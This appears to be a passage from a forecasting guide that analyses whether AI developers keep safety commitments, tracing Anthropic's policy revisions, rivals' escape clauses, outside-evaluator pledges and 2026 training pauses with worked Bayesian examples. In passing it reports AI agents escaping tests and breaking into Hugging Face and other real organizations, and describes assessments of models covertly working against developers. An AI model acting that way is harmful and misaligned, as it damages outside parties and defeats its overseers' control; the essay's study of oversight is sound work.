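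A vague trigger can still lead to more safeguards if the developer bears the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was well below a threshold. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had shown this and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need anyone's consent.

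Anthropic mostly kept this arrangement in version 3.0. The board and the Trust must now approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway.

The old policy also put several steps between the trigger and a pause, and at each step leaders who wanted to continue could conclude that they had done enough. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it thought this would rarely be necessary. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

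The right to amend can matter more than any of this. Under the current rules, the board has to consult the Trust about a change but does not need its agreement. Major changes still take time. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and got it a year later, so a developer could hardly use a rewrite that large to avoid a requirement that would take effect next month.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It amended one footnote, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights from stealing them. Anthropic reasoned that it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people misusing a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That may well be right, but forecasters should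 watch for even small changes made in the last days before a requirement applies.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

Most escape clauses concern competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 broadened this exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

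In Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. In the second situation, it promises to match or exceed their safety. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying anything while it does so.

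These promises don't cover a very plausible situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

OpenAI's clause, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, applies if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind used looser wording in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 review found that OpenAI's clause was still in place but that Google DeepMind's pause commitments were effectively gone.

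| Framework | How rivals affect the commitment | What the developer must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | It may lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3 | It must delay only if it clearly leads, or if all close rivals are demonstrably safe | Keep its unilateral safeguards and publish its reasoning |
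| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival has already gone ahead without comparable ones | Avoid raising overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt the protocols if others do not | The clause sets no conditions |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest to use, because the rival must already have acted and OpenAI must confirm it. Anthropic could have used its version 2 clause based on a prediction about a rival. Under version 3, Anthropic does not need an escape clause for most situations, because it has not promised to delay in them.

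Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about what rivals are doing therefore used to favor waiting and now favors going ahead.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a government can announce the best available policy, mean it, and later have good reason to abandon it. In one of their examples, a government does not want people to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect them. If people build houses there anyway, the government pays for dams rather than let a town flood, so people who foresee this go ahead and build.

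This is time inconsistency, in which the promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep when the time comes. The government can break its promise without having lied or changed its values, because its options changed once the houses were built. Similarly, a developer gains trust and recruits when it makes a safety commitment, but it has to give something up only when the commitment is triggered, and by then it has already had most of the benefit.

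Suppose a developer has promised to delay a model for three months if the safeguards are not ready. By delaying, it would lose 30 units in sales and competitive position. By breaking the promise, it would lose 20 in reputation. The developer also cares about safety, and it values waiting at 15 if no rival proceeds with a similar model. If a rival does proceed, much of the danger arrives anyway, so the developer values waiting at only 3.

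| | Safety benefit | Reputation saved | Total benefit of waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival proceeds | 15 | 20 | 35 | 30 | Wait |
| A rival proceeds | 3 | 20 | 23 | 30 | Go ahead |

The developer will rarely know what its rivals are about to do. If q is the probability that at least one proceeds, the benefit of waiting is:

20 + 15(1 − q) + 3q = 35 − 12q

This is at least 30 as long as q is no more than 5/12, or about 42%. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 85% chance of waiting. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, so the developer waits. If a fourth rival with the same chance of waiting joins, the chance that at least one proceeds rises to 48%, and the developer goes ahead. A developer can therefore break its promise even though each company in the race would probably have waited.

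A race also makes time inconsistency worse. A company loses more by waiting when its customers can switch to a rival's model, and breaking a promise damages its reputation less if other companies have already broken similar ones.

Two developers with the numbers in the table would both wait if each were confident that the other would, so good evidence about each other could lead both to keep their promises. Karnofsky doubts that the real race works like this, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would use a pause to catch up. If such a company gains by proceeding whatever the others do, evidence that they will wait won't persuade it to wait too.

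The length of the delay matters as much as what rivals do. A loss of 30 units over three months is 10 units a month. At that rate, the developer would lose 15 units from a six-week delay and would accept it even if a rival proceeded, assuming that the benefits stayed the same. It would lose 240 units from a two-year delay, and no plausible damage to its reputation would make it wait that long. Forecasters should therefore be much more willing to predict that a developer will keep a promise that requires a short delay than one that could stop it for years.

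### Rewriting instead of breaking

The developer would sometimes benefit from being unable to break its promise. Suppose people's trust in the promise is worth 10 to the developer, the trigger has a 30% chance of arriving, and a rival is certain to proceed. If the trigger arrived, the developer would lose 30 − 3, or 27, by keeping the promise. If it could bind itself to keep the promise anyway, it would expect to gain 10 − 0.3 × 27, or 1.9. Otherwise, it will break the promise when the trigger arrives, because it would lose only 20 by doing so. If people foresee this, they won't trust the promise, and the developer won't gain the 10.

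Most developers can avoid both waiting and breaching by changing the text of the commitment. Net of the safety benefit, waiting leaves the developer worse off by 15 if no rival proceeds and by 27 if one does. If rewriting the promise loses it only 10 in reputation, the developer does better to rewrite than to wait in both cases. Because it has the right to amend, the developer no longer keeps the promise even when no rival proceeds, as it otherwise would have.

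A forecaster therefore learns little from the consequences of a breach if the developer has time to rewrite the commitment. California's SB 53 makes breaches more expensive, but a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons. Such a law should lead to fewer breaches, but developers may revise some of the promises they would otherwise have broken. A developer surprised by its own test results may not have time to do that, so a sudden trigger is a better test of a promise than a foreseeable one.

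### How Anthropic's commitment to pause ended

In version 1.0 of its RSP (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached the next safety level before it had the required protections. It also set precise rules for testing, such as leaving a sixfold margin, measured in computing power and equivalent improvements, between the models it tested and the ones that might be dangerous.

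Version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it removed several of these details. Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to set an exact margin. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation.

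In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It was about to need ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so under that promise it would soon have had to define the tests for ASL-4. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

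By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the first of the AI research thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause if the ASL-3 security was already in place, but Anthropic would have had to publish, or at least write, a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own.

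Two weeks later it issued version 3.0.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict the model and pause training | No general commitment to pause |
| Security against state-backed attackers | A requirement at the highest thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
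| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the same category as chemical and biological ones | Not included |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | A new category, with reports on capabilities and monitoring |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards for each threshold | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Overall risk | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

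Anthropic weakened or dropped only promises about the future, not protections already in use. A forecaster would expect this because of time inconsistency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) then made several smaller changes. Readers had noticed that the remaining threshold for AI research, compressing two years of progress into one, could refer to either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. The new version specified faster AI progress. Models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic added that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

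In April, version 3.2 strengthened the Trust's oversight, including by giving it the power to approve outside reviewers. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It now covers models that could do work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need one of the few hundred or so leading specialists.

Version 3.4, in July, made the AI research threshold harder to reach. Suppose AI keeps progress at its past rate when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which could have met the threshold in version 3.1. It would not meet the threshold in version 3.4, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to capture runaway acceleration, not steady progress. The argument is reasonable,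 but the company was also revising a trigger that it was approaching.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says three problems together made its old policy unworkable: its thresholds proved ambiguous, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. On the ambiguity, Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to learn whether its models really helped people with biology. The results were unclear, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

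Anthropic cites the research organization RAND as evidence that the safeguards were too hard. RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, currently impossible. But the ASL-4 standard that version 3.0 removed corresponds to the level below, SL4. In May 2025 Anthropic had written that it believed its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

The company could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but it rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy. The option matters to a forecaster because a developer can follow the wording of a vague commitment while defining its terms so that it requires nothing meaningful.

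Karnofsky puts more emphasis on how the policy affected people inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown that he thought would achieve little. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

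If he is right about the pressure, forecasters should not estimate the trigger and the response separately. A developer is less likely to announce that it has met a condition when it would then have to give up more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model crosses a threshold. If the developer would admit this 90% of the time when doing so has few consequences, but only 50% of the time when a long pause follows, the chance of an announcement falls from 45% to 25%.

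Some later evidence supports this. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold in November 2026, when doing so no longer committed it to a general pause. This is only one case, and a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to be candid.

Karnofsky also thinks the distant targets had stopped motivating anyone. Staff had worked urgently to reach ASL-3, but for ASL-4 they had to choose between trying long shots and improving security gradually while hoping the requirements would not apply soon. He prefers ambitious, achievable goals. He also expected a pause to look like a false alarm if Anthropic could show only that it could not rule out danger.

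Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause later. Karnofsky did not think this was obviously wrong, but he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would conclude they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to make the change early and explain it.

### Could anyone have foreseen the problem?

One critic, Habryka, replied that many people had warned that written conditions for a pause would not ensure one, because leaders who disliked the result could change the conditions. Another commenter accepted that people should have expected adjustments to the safeguards, but thought few would have predicted that Anthropic would abandon the if-then structure altogether. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

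The old text supports the critics on ambiguity. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic anticipated a substantial period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. It had also promised to apply the safeguards whenever it was in doubt. Ambiguity alone therefore does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the old commitment. But ambiguity did undermine Anthropic's hope of persuading governments and rivals to act, and without them the promised safeguards became far harder to keep.

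Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organization GovAI, first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. Pausing would have meant falling behind. The escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even if it was not. They prefer dropping the promise openly because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

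They also list several objections. Without the commitment, releasing a dangerous model would hurt Anthropic's reputation less, so it becomes more likely. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

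They prefer dropping the promise partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Someone who had given a pause a 50% chance would see a much bigger loss in dropping it. They also note that Anthropic does not make clear whether it would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

### Signs in advance and hindsight

Readers of version 2.0 in October 2024 could see three signs that the commitment might not hold. First, Anthropic could amend the policy without outside consent. Second, the most important triggers and safeguards were vague, and the company's own executives judged whether they had been met. Third, the clause about rivals showed that Anthropic had already considered circumstances in which it would not keep the commitment. The changes of March and May 2025 were a further warning, because each removed a requirement shortly before it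 would have applied.

These three signs alone were not enough to predict that Anthropic would change the commitment. Many safety frameworks share them, and all three were present when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards as promised. The two cases differed mainly in how much they required of Anthropic. Anthropic says it could provide the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, while Karnofsky thought that protection against state-backed attackers might require a pause of several years. A forecaster who combined the three signs with that estimate had good grounds to predict that Anthropic would change the commitment before it had to pause.

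Outsiders could not have known, however, that the biology trial would be inconclusive or that Anthropic had been working on a rewrite since early 2025. They could have listed ways Anthropic might avoid the commitment, including the escape clause, an easy definition of ASL-4 and an open revision, but they had little basis for predicting which one it would use. Naming February 2026 as the revision date would have taken luck, so a forecaster who did so should not get much more credit than one who said "a revision within two years."

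The same reading now applies to version 3.4. If Anthropic has met its AI research threshold, as FutureSearch reports, whether it must delay depends mostly on how close its rivals are. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead doesn't apply while a rival is about to build a comparable model. Forecasters will learn more from promises that apply regardless of rivals, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections.

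### Back to the security audit

In the audit example, the developer's own staff decide whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and its leaders can change the promise. Rivals matter less than they do for a promise to pause, because publishing the audit does not delay the model.

Suppose publishing the audit would do the developer between 10 and 40 units of harm through embarrassment and lost contracts, with every value equally likely. Withholding it would do 20 units of harm to the developer's reputation, and publishing would earn 2 units of goodwill. Leaders who decide case by case will publish if the harm from publishing is below 22 units. The chance of that is 12/30, or 40%, which matches the original guess.

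If the developer can rewrite the promise beforehand at a cost of 12, it will publish the finding only if publishing costs less than 14, so the chance of publication falls from 40% to 4/30, or 13%. If the developer sees the finding coming half the time, the chance averages about 27%. Using 27% instead of 40%, with the weights on the developer's motives unchanged, lowers the overall forecast from 49% to 42%. The 45% starting probability from past commitments lies between these two forecasts, so a forecaster has little reason to move away from it without new evidence about this developer.

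## Revising the forecast on new evidence

Suppose the imaginary developer breaks another safety commitment before the security audit is due. The forecaster had given it a 49% chance of publishing the audit on time, based on a mixture of three assumptions about its intentions. To decide how far to lower that figure, the forecaster estimates how likely the breach was under each assumption and applies Bayes' rule.

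It helps to write these probabilities down before deciding how bad the news is, because otherwise it is easy to choose numbers that justify a first reaction.

### After a broken commitment

The developer's chance of publishing the audit on time was 0.9 under the binding assumption, 0.4 under the case-by-case assumption and 0.1 under the publicity assumption. If the broken commitment was about as hard to keep as the audit commitment, the chances of a breach were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each assumption's new weight is its old weight multiplied by its chance of a breach, divided by the sum of those products for all three assumptions.

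| Assumption | Old weight | Chance of a breach | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Case by case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Publicity | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.51 | 1 |

The chance that the developer keeps its next commitment is now 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.1, or about 32%. It fell from 49% mainly because the binding assumption lost four-fifths of its weight. Case-by-case judgement gained only a little weight, because a breach was not much more likely under it (60%) than overall (51%).

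This calculation holds the 0.4 fixed, but the breach is also evidence about how often leaders who decide case by case keep their commitments. Suppose the forecaster had thought the right figure was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. A breach is twice as probable under 0.2 as under 0.6, so the average falls from 0.4 to 0.33, and the forecast for the next commitment falls to 28%.

The circumstances of a breach also matter. Even a developer that takes its promises seriously might break one when a rival is about to release a better model, so a breach under that pressure is only weak evidence that the developer doesn't care about its promises. It is much stronger evidence if the developer could have kept the promise by posting a short notice on its website.

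| Circumstances of the breach | Binding | Case by case | Publicity | Forecast for the next ordinary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy competitive pressure | 40% | 85% | 95% | 40% |
| As hard to keep as the audit | 10% | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| Very easy to keep | 2% | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The three middle columns give the chance of a breach under each assumption. The numbers are invented, but any reasonable numbers would put the rows in the same order.

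A breach under pressure still matters to someone forecasting whether the developer will keep another promise under the same pressure. In the first row, the chance of keeping such a promise falls from an already low 26% or so before the breach to 20% afterwards. The forecaster learns fairly little about the developer's intentions from the breach, but already had good reason to expect broken promises in a race.

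In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. That change belongs near the top of the table, although it was a revision and not a breach. Karnofsky thought that keeping the old policy might have required a pause of several years, so a company that took its promises seriously could still have revised this one.

### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

Two pledges made in September 2026 are a good test of the method, because outsiders could soon compare them with what the companies did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one of them from an essay Amodei published that month. Amodei proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods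 and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access immediately.

Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on September 12. OpenAI was then under pressure because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

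After Altman's pledge, a forecaster should have raised the probability that OpenAI would admit such evaluators by mid-2027, but not to anywhere near 100%. Suppose it was 20% before the pledge. Altman might have been 80% likely to make the pledge if OpenAI was going to admit them by then, and 30% likely if it was not, because matching a rival's promise in a post takes a few minutes and earns good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

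OpenAI's support for the bill is weak evidence in the same direction. A company that planned to avoid keeping its promise would have less reason to want a law requiring it to do so. But the law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and if the bill fails, having supported it does not oblige a company to do anything.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic started to carry out its promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

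Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Many ordinary employees of a large company probably lack access to some of this material too, so "employee-like" seems a fair description of METR's access.

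Publication had been harder to agree on. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

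Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has set up three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

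METR reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic Risk Report under very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers also had extensive unpublished data, and Anthropic could only redact their review.

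In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. That second conclusion is useful evidence that the access was genuine, because a company that wanted evaluators only for show would have tried harder to stop them from publishing awkward findings.

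METR, a nonprofit, discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. The redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's good faith, because an honest company that had just let outsiders study how it speeds up its research would redact heavily, as would a company with something to hide.

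METR's main finding in that assessment was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This should raise the chance that any commitment tied to the threshold now applies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic will honor that commitment.

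People also updated on the report by very different amounts. Mowshowitz moved only slightly, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar acceleration for some time. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Each of them could have been updating correctly, because forecasters have less reason to change a forecast when they already expected the news.

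Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has within the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. These ties hardly affect the chance that Anthropic will keep letting METR in, but they matter more to someone deciding how far to trust METR if it later reports that Anthropic has kept some other promise.

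Anthropic has delivered the access, but it promised ongoing access, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge that. METR's first assessment under the new terms also measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. That is a different task from checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, which Amodei had listed first among the evaluators' tasks.

### OpenAI's four agreements

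On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside research organizations to serve as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the safety of AI models. OpenAI called this the first phase and gave each assessor a different subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Records and saved versions of the model from that run only |
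| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with approved staff to talk to |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

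METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that people evaluating unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

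Apollo published the most detailed terms. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

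Goodfire's agreement looks the least like an inspection of the four OpenAI signed. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that it resembles contract work for OpenAI. He was glad about all four because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but he concluded that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

Outside researchers objected mostly to the limits on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee without approval contacts the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessment teams.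 The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral, but the assessors' published terms support its main complaint.

Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the gap that matters most for forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer is following its policy. If the developer is violating it, evaluators with broad access have an 80% chance of finding the violation, and evaluators with narrow access have a 20% chance. If the developer is following it, both teams have a 95% chance of reporting no problems. A clean report from the team with broad access then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75, and raises the forecast to 92%. A clean report from the team with narrow access has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, and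 raises the forecast only to 73%.

Even broad access has limits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do unless someone also requires the companies to fix the problems the testers find.

Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack were harsher. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having those conversations, given Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon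 quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

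OpenAI also said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz accepted that they might satisfy the Accord, but he took OpenAI's omission of Altman's earlier and stronger pledge as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

### Will OpenAI grant employee-like access by mid-2027?

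Altman set no date for his pledge, so the forecaster has to add one. The forecaster could ask whether, by June 30, 2027, at least one outside team will have continuing access to OpenAI's systems, internal messages and staff, comparable to what the company's own safety researchers have. The team would also have to be free to check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices, and it would have to confirm publicly that it has this access and freedom.

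The forecaster starts at 40%, the figure reached after Altman's pledge. Anthropic's agreement with METR might have raised it a little, by showing that such access is practical, and the report that OpenAI wanted control over publication might have lowered it. For simplicity, the forecaster assumes these effects cancel out, then lists what might have happened by mid-November and how likely each outcome was.

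| What might have happened by mid-November | If OpenAI will grant the access | If it will not | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access for at least one team | 50% | 5% | 87% |
| Limited pilots | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| No agreements yet | 10% | 15% | 31% |

OpenAI chose limited pilots. The probability of that choice was 0.4 if it was going to grant the access and 0.8 if it was not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. The odds therefore fall from 0.67 to 0.33, and the forecast from 40% to 25%.

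In the table, the pilots lower the forecast slightly more than no agreements would, even though they are better for safety. This is because signed terms show what OpenAI was willing to give, whereas silence could have meant that talks about something broader were still going on. The difference is small enough that a forecaster who put more weight on silence as a bad sign could easily reverse it.

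The ratio of 0.5 is a judgement. Companies often test an arrangement on a small scale first, and OpenAI says it plans to go further. A forecaster who finds this reassuring might use 0.8 and end up at 35%. Another might think that a company intending to keep the pledge would at least have mentioned it, and so use 0.3 and end up at 17%.

The next evidence is the dismissed researchers' statements. Much of what they say is that the terms are narrow and fall short of the pledge, which the forecaster already knows from the terms themselves. To avoid counting that fact twice, the forecaster needs to estimate how probable the statements were once the terms were public. Perhaps there was a 90% chance that the researchers would criticize the agreements if OpenAI was not going to grant the access, and a 72% chance if it was, because dismissed employees would probably criticize narrow pilots either way.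 Dividing 72% by 90% gives a ratio of 0.8, which lowers the forecast from 25% to 21%.

Their testimony deserves some weight because part of it is new. Outsiders could not have known that Balesni's colleagues were unable to explain the negotiations. Their inability to do so suggests that people close to the work had no plan for delivering what Altman promised. But using another ratio of 0.5 would lower the forecast to 14%, and using 0.5 for each of the three researchers would lower it to 4%, even though, as Mowshowitz notes, they mostly say the same things. The news articles about the agreements justify hardly any further update, since they draw on the same announcements and many of the same critics.

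Forecasters can also double-count good news. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. That plan was part of the November announcement, so the 0.5 should already reflect it. The forecaster should update again if the second assessment starts on those terms.

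Some events before mid-2027 would justify larger changes. If OpenAI gave METR access to its internal messages and let it choose whom to interview, the forecast would rise from 21% to 57%, because that step might be five times as probable if full access was coming as if it wasn't. If Apollo's four months ended and OpenAI announced nothing to follow them, a likelihood ratio of 0.4 would be reasonable, and the forecast would fall to about 10%.

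### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in August 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) connects both decisions to a wave of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

OpenAI paused release-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company was worried about Astra's cyber capabilities, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that its agents could escape a test and harm an outside company.

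Anthropic reported its measures on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It paused the higher-risk training environments for several weeks and also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. In July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

Anthropic paused this training in August, six months after it dropped its general promise to pause. It is not known to have paused while the promise was in force. Anyone who concluded in February that Anthropic would no longer stop for safety was mistaken. But the August pause does not prove that the old commitment still applies, because Anthropic's leaders can end a pause of this kind whenever they choose.

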